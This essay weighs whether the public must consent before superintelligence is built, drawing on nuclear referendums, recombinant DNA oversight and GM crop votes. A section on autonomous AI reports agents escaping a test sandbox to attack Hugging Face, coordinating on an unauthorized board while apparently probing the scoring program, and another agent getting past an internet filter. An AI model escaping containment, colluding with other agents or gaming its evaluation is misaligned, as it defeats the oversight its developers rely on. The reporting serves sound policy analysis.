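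Grandi (2026), in *Nucleare*, argues that this parliament lacks the political standing to override two referendums and calls for a third. He cites a 2012 ruling by Italy's Constitutional Court that, on his reading, lets parliament restore a repealed law only if the political situation has changed, and he says nobody has asked voters whether it has. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* says the law doesn't violate the constitution, though the earlier votes still carry weight. The survey suggests that many Italians have changed their minds in the fifteen years since the second referendum, but a new referendum would settle the matter much better.

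Swiss citizens can force a vote on a new federal law before it takes effect by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants, and in 2017 they approved a law banning them. Parliament now wants to allow them again. Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026) reports that the government has confirmed 78,922 valid signatures against the change. A vote could take place on 28 February 2027 at the earliest, according to tvsvizzera.it's *Nuove centrali atomiche, inoltrato referendum*.

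### Asilomar and the Cambridge citizens' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

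Asilomar is rightly famous as an example of restraint. Scientists put off work they badly wanted to do, without a law requiring it and before anyone had been hurt, and the pause seems to have held. But the public took no part in it. Most of those who judged the danger hoped to run the experiments themselves, and they largely left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Dahl's objection to guardians applies here too, since expertise in microbes didn't qualify biologists to decide how much risk their neighbors should bear.

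Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a say in Harvard's 1976 plan to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work that required fairly strict containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often opposed the university, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month pause, which it later extended. The city then appointed a citizens' board that included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former city councillor. None of its members worked on recombinant DNA. Over about four months, the board questioned scientists on both sides of the dispute.

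In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council made the recommendations city law the following month, and the city still regulates such work. The rules clearly didn't prevent Cambridge from becoming one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably explain most of that success.

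The Cambridge review may be the best example of a public giving informed consent to a new technology in advance. Laypeople had time to study the technology, could have recommended a ban, and reported to a council that voters could replace. But the decision covered only one city of about 100,000 people, and if the board had refused, Harvard's biologists could have done their experiments in another town.

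### Decisions on genetically modified crops

In November 2005, just over 55% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops (Buhl, *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*). The government, parliament and large business associations had opposed it, according to *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat* (Marjanović, 2026). The ban still allowed field trials for research. In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to GM plants. Parliament has nevertheless extended the ban four times, most recently to the end of 2030.

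The Swiss ban has an expiry date, as Jefferson wanted for all laws, but it has been extended from the five years that voters approved to 25. Voters may soon decide on genetic engineering again. In February 2026 campaigners submitted enough signatures to force a national vote on requiring labels and a risk assessment for every genetically engineered organism, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*.

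In the summer of 2003, Britain held a six-week public debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?", which the government paid for and an independent board ran. People organized several hundred meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Just over half of those who replied said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The participants had chosen to take part and were not typical of the public, and a representative survey found far more people undecided. The board also set up small discussion groups of people who had not volunteered for the debate. These people were less hostile at the start, but many became more doubtful as they learned more.

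The government was free to disregard all this, and in 2004 it chose to judge GM crops case by case. It approved one variety of maize, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the variety, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially, though shoppers and supermarkets are at least as responsible for that as the debate. Since November 2025, England has allowed companies to market some gene-edited plants under lighter rules. Most individuals who responded to the government's 2021 consultation had opposed such a change.

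"GM Nation?" let people express their views but did not let them decide. That helps a government learn what people think, but it is closer to an opinion poll than to the vote in Austria.

### Whether publics refuse whatever is new

Despite Zwentendorf and the Swiss ban, the record as a whole doesn't suggest that people reject anything unfamiliar. In 1998 Swiss voters rejected, by two to one, an initiative that would have banned patents on genetically modified organisms and research on genetically modified animals. In Sweden, 58% of those who took part in the 1980 referendum chose an option that allowed twice as many reactors as were then running. In New Zealand, a royal commission on genetic modification heard evidence for a year and in 2001 recommended proceeding with caution.

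Lithuania's votes are harder to interpret. In 2008 about 91% of valid votes were for keeping the Ignalina nuclear plant running, although its design resembled Chernobyl's. In 2012 about 65% were against building a new one. Voters may have preferred whatever already existed, or they may have objected to the expense of a new plant when Ignalina had already been paid for.

Governments tend to hold a referendum only when a technology already has strong opponents. The votes on nuclear power in Sweden and Italy all came soon after a nuclear accident. Referendums therefore probably make publics look more hostile to technology than they are.

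These cases are too few to show more than that informed people can decide either for or against a technology, as one would hope if they are really deciding. The Cambridge board, which had the most time to learn, said yes, while the British discussion groups became less favourable as they learned more.

### What made it possible to ask

These decisions were all about something definite. Zwentendorf was a specific building, and everyone knew what would follow from either result. Even the Swiss ban covered an act that a farmer either performs or doesn't. Voters never faced such a definite choice about the internet.

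Where people's answers were binding, a single authority could also enforce them without agreement from anyone abroad. Austria's parliament could refuse to license a reactor, and the Cambridge council could forbid an experiment within the city.

Waiting caused little disruption, too. The pause in Cambridge delayed Harvard's biologists by several months, and Swiss farmers went on planting ordinary maize. Roosevelt's advisers in 1942 did not believe they could safely wait. Austria could also refuse permanently because, although it wrote off an expensive plant, it had plenty of hydroelectric power and could burn coal or import electricity. People who depended on farming had no comparable alternative.

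Austrian and Swiss voters could also learn from countries that had already adopted the technology. When Austria voted in 1978, Britain and the United States had been running commercial reactors for two decades, and when Switzerland voted in 2005, American farmers had been harvesting GM crops for nearly ten years. Voters could draw on this experience while they were still free to refuse, which spared them much of Collingridge's dilemma. But this depended on other countries going first, usually without asking their own publics. The research in Cambridge was new everywhere, so the board there had to rely on experts' estimates and extra precautions.

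A refusal was usually easier to undo than an acceptance would have been. Austria could change its law and license a reactor, and Sweden and Italy have already changed theirs. If Switzerland builds new nuclear plants, later voters can close them but will still have the waste, which opponents say must be stored safely for more than a million years. Refusing also has lasting effects. Near Zwentendorf, Austrian utilities built a power station that burned coal until 2019, and the warming it caused will last longer than the station.

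### Living with the neighbours' choices

In spring 1986, less than eight years after Austrians rejected nuclear power, rain brought down fallout from Chernobyl, making Austria one of the most contaminated countries in Europe outside the Soviet Union. Around 2000 the Czech Republic started up a nuclear plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. Austrians blocked border crossings in protest, and their government negotiated some safety commitments but couldn't stop the plant.

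Danes had no vote in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, although the Barsebäck reactors stood about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden closed the reactors in 1999 and 2005, partly because of years of Danish complaints. Closing reactors doesn't necessarily end a country's use of nuclear power. After Italy closed its own, it became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear electricity.

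Pressure can also come through trade. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 to treat some gene-edited plants much like conventionally bred ones, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. Switzerland, which is outside the European Union, doesn't have to follow, but Buhl points out that holding out gets harder with every country that loosens its rules. According to the headline of Schuller's article in *Gentech*, the European decision forces Switzerland to act. Swiss voters can still refuse such plants, but importers might then have to keep gene-edited food separate, and shoppers would probably pay for that.

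Lithuania's government had already promised to close the Ignalina nuclear plant as a condition of joining the European Union. In a 2008 referendum, a majority of voters chose to keep it open, but the vote failed because turnout was 48%, just under the required half. The plant closed at the end of 2009.

Each of these votes or consultations concerned what one city or country would do, and people elsewhere could use the technology whatever the answer. None covered an irreversible change to the whole world. The nearest thing to a worldwide consultation was probably World Wide Views on Global Warming, which the Danish Board of Technology coordinated in September 2009. About 4,000 people in 38 countries spent a day discussing climate policy, and most of them wanted a strong and urgent agreement. Governments meeting in Copenhagen that December failed to reach a binding one. The participants could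 only give advice, and they were asked for it more than a century after the warming began.

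## Whether superintelligence differs in kind or in degree

Austrians could reject nuclear power whatever their neighbours chose. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence in that way, but hardly anyone has been able to opt out of industry or a warmer climate either. Some people who work on AI policy therefore describe superintelligence as a larger version of earlier changes. LawAI, a legal research institute, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

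On that definition, the difference is only one of degree. A feature of superintelligence makes it different in kind only if no past transition had that feature and it changes what authorization requires. The internet was the first of the five transitions to run on computers, but that doesn't count because it didn't change what a legislature needed in order to approve the internet. A feature that nuclear weapons already had doesn't count either, however alarming it is.

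| Transition | Time taken | Who could have decided | What they knew | Who had a vote | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Thousands of years in most places | Nobody beyond a band or village | How to grow food, not that billions would depend on it | Perhaps the members of a band, on local questions | Farming in some places, but not everywhere |
| Industrialization | About 90 years in Britain | Parliament in part, and mill owners one by one | That machines were displacing workers, not when wages would rise | About 5% of UK adults in 1831 | Particular industries and working conditions |
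| Fossil fuels | Over two centuries, and still going | Governments and energy companies | Very little at first, a good deal after 1965 | Most adults in democracies by 1965, but not foreigners or the unborn | Most of the burning, but little of the warming |
| Nuclear weapons | Under four years | Roosevelt and a few advisers | Roughly what the bomb would do | Voters who didn't know about it | The warheads, but not the basic knowledge |
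| Internet | About 30 years | Officials, Congress, then companies and users | What the network was for, not how far people would come to need it | Americans, through Congress, on narrow questions | Single services easily, the network only at great cost |
| Superintelligence | Unknown | A few companies, and the governments that could stop them | That it might kill everyone, but not how likely this is | Nobody so far | Everything, because nobody has built it |

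The last row is partly guesswork. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, the comparison is pointless, but what follows assumes that he might be wrong.

### Features that nuclear weapons already had

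Earlier technologies also raised the possibility of killing everyone. Physicists in 1942 briefly worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a large nuclear war could have killed much of humanity at any time since the 1960s. But the estimates for AI are far higher. Arthur Compton reportedly would have accepted a risk of about three in a million. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams, and the lower figure is about 33,000 times the risk Compton would have accepted.

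*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several estimates like Hinton's. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which covers more than extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI ever outperforms people at every task.

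None of these figures came from a physical calculation like the one at Los Alamos. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, according to *At a glance*, their guide to their essays. Their argument is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

Nuclear weapons also arrived quickly, in under four years. In a 1955 essay, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, blamed the dangers of his time on "the rapidity of progress". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the essay at length.

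AI might move faster still if it speeds up its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an outside count. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), by the policy analyst Dean Ball for the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that within a year or two each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

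Independent evidence is less dramatic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even very fast research would change society slowly. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing AI methods from turning them into products and getting people to use them well. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* offers a current example. OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to solve 377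 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still can't provide a chatbot that sorts out a funds transfer.

Slow adoption doesn't protect people from harms that require no adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for any organization to change how it works. If AI does move quickly, a public will have less time and less information for its decision, which makes authorization harder to get without changing what counts as authorization.

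The builders of AI have also warned publicly that it could do great harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think the technology carried no risk, then added that building it was one of the best ways for the species to advance. Common Dreams reported that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of a self-improving system.

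The hydrogen bomb is a closer precedent than the atomic bomb, because most of the warnings from inside the Manhattan Project stayed secret. In February 1950, a few weeks after Truman announced his decision to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard told American radio listeners that such bombs could be designed to kill everyone on Earth with fallout. Hans Bethe took part in the same broadcast and later helped design the weapon.

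AI companies may have mixed motives for warning that AI is dangerous. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate its open-source competitors out of existence. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) grants that the industry's leaders may be acting out of self-interest, but argues that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. People who say their work might kill everyone can't later plead ignorance the way the first mill owners to burn coal could. Like surgeons who expect a serious risk, they have more reason to ask for consent first, but they would need the public's consent even if they expected less danger.

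Finally, only a few people, all publicly known, are making the main decisions. In an interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people deciding. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

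Groups as small as the handful of companies trying to build superintelligence have made such decisions before. Six men were in charge of Roosevelt's atomic policy, and six ministers chose to build a British bomb. They had a better claim to decide than the companies do, because they held public office or answered to people who did. Unelected deciders aren't new either, since nobody elected the mill owners. It matters more for consent that a handful of companies could wait for the public's answer, which early farmers never could.

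Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A long pause would therefore need at least two governments, and probably more, but that is a familiar problem from arms control.

### A technology that acts by itself

A steam engine does not act by itself. The nearest precedents for a technology that does are living things, such as crops that seed themselves in the next field, and computer worms. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, spreading much faster than he had intended. But the worm only followed his instructions and could not work out new ones when it met an obstacle.

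Current AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes find ways around obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and believed it had isolated them from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

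OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents: one in May that involved RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that similar incidents could go unreported.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to contain them afterwards, so the attack should not be read as an attempted takeover. But hundreds of agents got past a limit that OpenAI had set and believed was working.

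When the Cambridge city council approved recombinant DNA research in 1977, it attached conditions and only had to trust Harvard's biologists to follow them, because the bacteria couldn't plan a way around them. If a legislature licensed an AI system on the condition that it never connect to the internet, the legislature would have to trust the company and would also need good evidence that the system couldn't get around the condition. Without that evidence, the legislature wouldn't really be approving a system that stays offline, even if the licence required one.

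No earlier transition required this, so by the test it is a difference in kind, though a fairly modest one, because engineers may be able to supply the evidence. The Statement on Superintelligence already calls for something similar, a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be controllable.

### Losing the power to decide again

After each of the five transitions, people could no longer go back, but they could still change a great deal about its terms. British miners in 1912 could not end the country's dependence on coal, but about a million of them went on strike, and within weeks Parliament passed a law on minimum wages in the mines. Superintelligence might take away even this power to change the terms.

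Single countries have lost the power to change their government before. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had already arrested many of the Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. The law was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament completely, and it renewed the law. Germans regained the power to change their government only because foreign armies defeated the Nazis. If all of humanity lost that power, nobody outside could restore it.

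In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, all humans will die. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, give some of the reasons. Developers train an AI system with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. They don't write its goals in by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. If it became far more capable than people and its goals didn't include their survival, it might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

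The certainty in the book's title is hard to share, because nobody has built or tested the kind of system the book describes. The proposal from Scher and colleagues requires only the much weaker claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system turning against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, the people in charge have less reason to listen to everyone else. The miners of 1912 got their law because the country ran on coal and only they could dig it. If machines had dug it, Parliament could have ignored them. Citizens might keep their votes for some time, but they would have less and less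 to bargain with if a government disregarded the results.

On this account, losing control would look much like the spread of farming, with many sensible local choices and no single step at which to ask for consent. It would also be hard to prevent with the bills introduced in autumn 2026, because each firm could replace its staff with systems that fall well short of any legal definition of superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism rather than a measured trend. Governments could counteract it, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, but they would have to do so while their citizens still had the power to insist on it.

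*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long such a situation could last. It uses "lock-in" to mean fixing the values that guide a society, a stronger sense than economists give the term. Past regimes changed partly because their leaders died. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later Nikita Khrushchev, one of his lieutenants, denounced him. The paper argues that an institution run by AI systems could avoid this problem by storing an exact record of its goals, making many copies, and correcting any copy that drifted from the rest. If it also had no serious rival, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper claims that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. The AI systems wouldn't have to rebel for it to happen. Nielsen makes a similar point when he writes that a completely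 obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why this would affect authorization itself. Legislatures already hand decisions to bodies that know more than they do, such as central banks. This is acceptable because legislators can follow the bank's reasons, see what happens to prices and change the law if they are unhappy. All of this assumes that the overseer and the overseen are roughly comparable in what they can understand, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability".

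A superintelligent authority would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. Rost tests such an authority against six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might repair two of them, but he argues that the other two need new political theory. People couldn't follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and they would live under a power they couldn't effectively challenge, even if it always treated them well. Ordinary safeguards usually back one another up, but here they would tend to fail together because they all depend on people being able to check what the authority is doing.

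Rost discusses a superintelligence with an official role in government. A system that only ever designed medicines would raise fewer of these problems.

Sweden's parliament could legitimately overrule voters on which side of the road to drive on partly because voters could replace its members. A parliament that approved something that ended everyone's power to reconsider would be using its authority to abolish what justified that authority. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill similarly argued that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting his choices is his freedom, which the contract gives up.

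This loss passes both parts of the test, because no earlier transition involved it for everyone and it changes what authorization requires. It also creates a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence. If people have no right to give up their successors' power to decide, even overwhelming public buy-in couldn't authorize a superintelligence that would take that power away. The public could still approve one that left the power intact, but someone would first have to show that it would.

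### Whether AI will stay under control

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this argument's premise. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence isn't a single scale on which a machine could pass humans. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore compare an AI system acting alone with a person using AI, and they expect the person to do about as well in most areas that matter.

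"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but that AI systems need not therefore gain enough power to escape control. It says people can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers like those that stock exchanges use to halt trading. The paper also argues that markets should help, since careless companies often lose out. For example, among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has had the best safety record and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and its owner closed it down.

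Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. This weakens the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance.

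The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for them because one of the controls they recommend, limiting what a system can reach, failed in July. They could reply that this was a badly secured test and that companies learn from such failures. That reply is reasonable for the agents of 2026, but less reassuring for systems that are much better at finding weaknesses than the people who guard them.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about how dangerous AI is. According to their reply, he concludes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI isn't normal, because even its developers don't know what new abilities a system will have. He thinks this justifies extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals fix their software and screening orders for synthetic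 DNA. They doubt that governments can keep AI scarce, because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium and competitors can match the best systems within months.

The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about", but that AI's effects would take decades. The 2025 essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's but makes no definite claims about what might come after it. It also leaves out military AI, which a government might use to make itself impossible to remove. So Narayanan and Kapoor offer good reasons to expect people to keep control for some time, but not forever.

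Events at OpenAI show that developers can still stop. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). In September, an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

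These pauses are strong evidence that people haven't yet lost the power to decide, and that nothing about the technology forces a company to continue. They are much weaker evidence that the public has that power, because OpenAI chose when to stop and will choose when to start again, and its competitors didn't have to join.

### When a difference of degree is enough

One can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor and still believe that the public should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A nurse needs little more than a nod before taking a patient's temperature, but a surgeon needs a signature before removing a lung. The two procedures differ only in degree, in how much could go wrong and how well the patient could recover from a mistake.

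Expected deaths give a rough idea of the scale. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, the expected toll is still 820,000, more than a hundred times the roughly 7,000 that Compton's limit implied in 1945. The toll falls to Compton's level only if the estimate is more than 100,000 times too high. Newport may think it is, but it would take a lot of confidence to let everyone else's safety depend on that judgment.

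This calculation leaves out the lives that AI might save. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that "destroy humanity" becomes much more plausible when replaced with "save humanity", since AI could help develop vaccines or prevent famines. The public might well accept some risk in return. But whether the benefits are worth the risk is the kind of moral judgement that Robert Dahl thought experts were no better at than anyone else. People should weigh the benefits when they are asked, but the benefits don't remove the need to ask them.

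A more serious difficulty is where to draw the line. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments which restrict AI because it is abnormal will claim the same powers over every later technology with dangerous uses. They are most suspicious of rules that guard against harms nobody has yet seen, burden people who haven't caused the harm, and bypass the normal process of making law. A ban on superintelligence would guard against unseen harms and burden people who haven't caused them. But it wouldn't bypass the normal process if a legislature passed it after an open debate, which is the kind of process that people who demand authorization are asking for.

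The line can be useful without being sharp. It could be drawn around technologies that put most of humanity at serious risk and leave little chance of recovery. Social media and gene-edited wheat wouldn't qualify. The hydrogen bomb would have, so anyone who relies on this argument should also say that Truman ought to have sought an informed public's consent in 1949.

An argument from degree supports asking the public before anyone builds superintelligence, and it gives the public the right to say yes. The permanent ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would need a stronger justification, such as evidence that no superintelligence could leave people able to change their minds.

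## Whether the historical record defeats the demand for prior consent

Farming, industry, fossil fuels, the atomic bomb and the internet all arrived before any public had agreed to them, and some people conclude that superintelligence can too. Others argue that a society can't consent to anything, that voters would have kept humanity poor, or that people have already agreed to AI by using it. Writing out the premises of these arguments makes it easier to see where each goes wrong.

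### The argument from precedent

1. No public agreed in advance to any of the five transitions.
2. Those transitions were acceptable all the same.
3. If earlier transitions were acceptable without prior consent, the next one doesn't need it.
4. So nobody needs the public's prior consent to build superintelligence.

The historical claim is broadly true, although Congress did authorize parts of the internet. The weak point is the word "acceptable", which can mean that a change turned out well or that somebody had a right to impose it. Defenders of the argument usually show the first and then assume the second.

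In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected James Phipps, his gardener's eight-year-old son, with cowpox, and some weeks later with smallpox, to see whether the boy would fall ill. He stayed healthy, and vaccination eventually wiped out smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Few experiments have done more good, but no ethics committee today would let a doctor do the same to a child, and nobody cites Jenner's success as a reason to allow it.

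Earlier inventors also had a better excuse for not asking the public. The journalist Sigal Samuel points out that nobody could easily have consulted a large public before the printing press or the telegraph existed. She adds that those inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity, and that governments did try to jointly limit technologies that might, through treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Countries already had these weapons when they signed, so the treaties are precedents for collective control rather than prior consent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which she also mentions, is closer to prior consent because governments promised not to put nuclear weapons into orbit before any country was known to have done so.

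Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, offers a more sympathetic version of the argument. He writes that agriculture would have felt like an existential risk to a hunter-gatherer tribe because it threatened everything that mattered to them, but that the world is much larger than such tribes. He expects people and AI systems to coexist peacefully. But many of those tribes would have been right to be afraid. In Britain, farmers from the continent seem to have largely replaced the foragers, and the later achievements of the farmers' descendants would have been little comfort to the last foragers.

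### The verdict of the survivors

Most people today probably think that farming and industry were worth it. But a survey of the living leaves out many of the people with the best reason to disagree, such as a weaver who died poor in 1835 or the foragers whom farmers drove off their land.

Hindsight is even less reliable about the risk of extinction. Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a civilization that invents a weapon with a 50% chance of destroying it. About 500 civilizations survive, and a historian in any of them can truthfully write that no technology has ever destroyed her civilization. If the chance had been only one in 1,000, about 999 historians could write the same sentence. So a historian can learn very little from that sentence about how dangerous the weapon was. Some philosophers would say that her survival is still evidence of a low risk, because more historians survive when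 weapons are safer, but even they shouldn't treat it as proof.

Survivors can learn more from disasters that don't kill everyone and from near misses. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Eight decades without a nuclear war are evidence that such a war is unlikely in any given year, since most nuclear wars would leave somebody to record them. But the 1983 false alarm makes that record less reassuring.

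The researcher David Manheim challenges the claim that the earlier transitions were acceptable. He argues that for about 10,000 years agriculture harmed the vast majority of the people it first affected, and that industrialization did the same for about a century. He accepts that later generations gained enormously, but he sees no reason why people living through the changes should have cared.

Manheim makes an exception for technologies such as vaccines, sanitation, refrigeration and bicycles, which he thinks helped people from the start. He suggests that inventions that change how people produce things and organize themselves tend to help the powerful first. He gives 2-to-1 odds that, if superintelligence has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree it did more harm than good for a time.

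His account of the past is too bleak in places. Early farmers in China kept their body size, and economists still dispute how much British workers gained before 1840. He supports some other examples, such as writing and ironworking, with ChatGPT's answers to a question he admits was leading. Electricity fits his pattern badly, since most households benefited as soon as they had it. But he needs only the weaker claim that many of the first people affected lost heavily without compensation, and there is good evidence for that. People alive now would be the first generation to live with superintelligence, so their position is closer to that of the weavers than to that of later generations.

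### Whether a society can consent

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposed giving AI agents legal rights, such as property rights, so that they would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. In a June 2025 discussion under the post, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control untrustworthy AI systems, wrote that AI development risked disempowering people violently and without their consent. He added that a substantial risk could be acceptable if people broadly agreed to it in return for the benefits, but he doubted that they had.

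Barnett replied by asking whether society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. He called collective consent "not meaningful or practically achievable in these cases" and said he preferred to compare costs and benefits. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individuals can consent, but a whole society can't.
2. Nobody can have a duty to obtain consent that can't exist.
3. Where consent can't exist, people should do whatever has the largest benefits after subtracting the costs.
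4. So people should decide whether to build superintelligence by comparing its costs and benefits.

Barnett is right about agriculture, since no early farmer could have asked humanity for consent. But societies can make binding decisions about whether to authorize a technology, as Austrians did when they voted on a reactor in 1978.

Comparing harms and benefits doesn't replace such a decision either, because somebody has to say how much each one matters. Suppose a new system would probably cure most cancers but had a 2% chance of leaving people permanently unable to change their governments. Nobody can calculate whether the system is worth that risk without first deciding how bad losing that power would be.

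Greenblatt then suggested a thought experiment. A hundred randomly chosen literate English speakers would spend several months reading about the issue and questioning experts. They would then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment people should accept in return for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good idea. He asked Barnett what he expected them to conclude, and whether he would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him.

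Barnett doubted the panel would show what people really want, because people think differently about large moral questions than about their own lives. He also thought a few months was too short, and compared the panel to letting people who had read about vaccines online take over vaccine policy from people with doctorates. His best guess was that the panel would mostly defer to experts and let AI continue at about its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation. He doubted even a vote to pause would change his mind much, though he said it would depend on the details.

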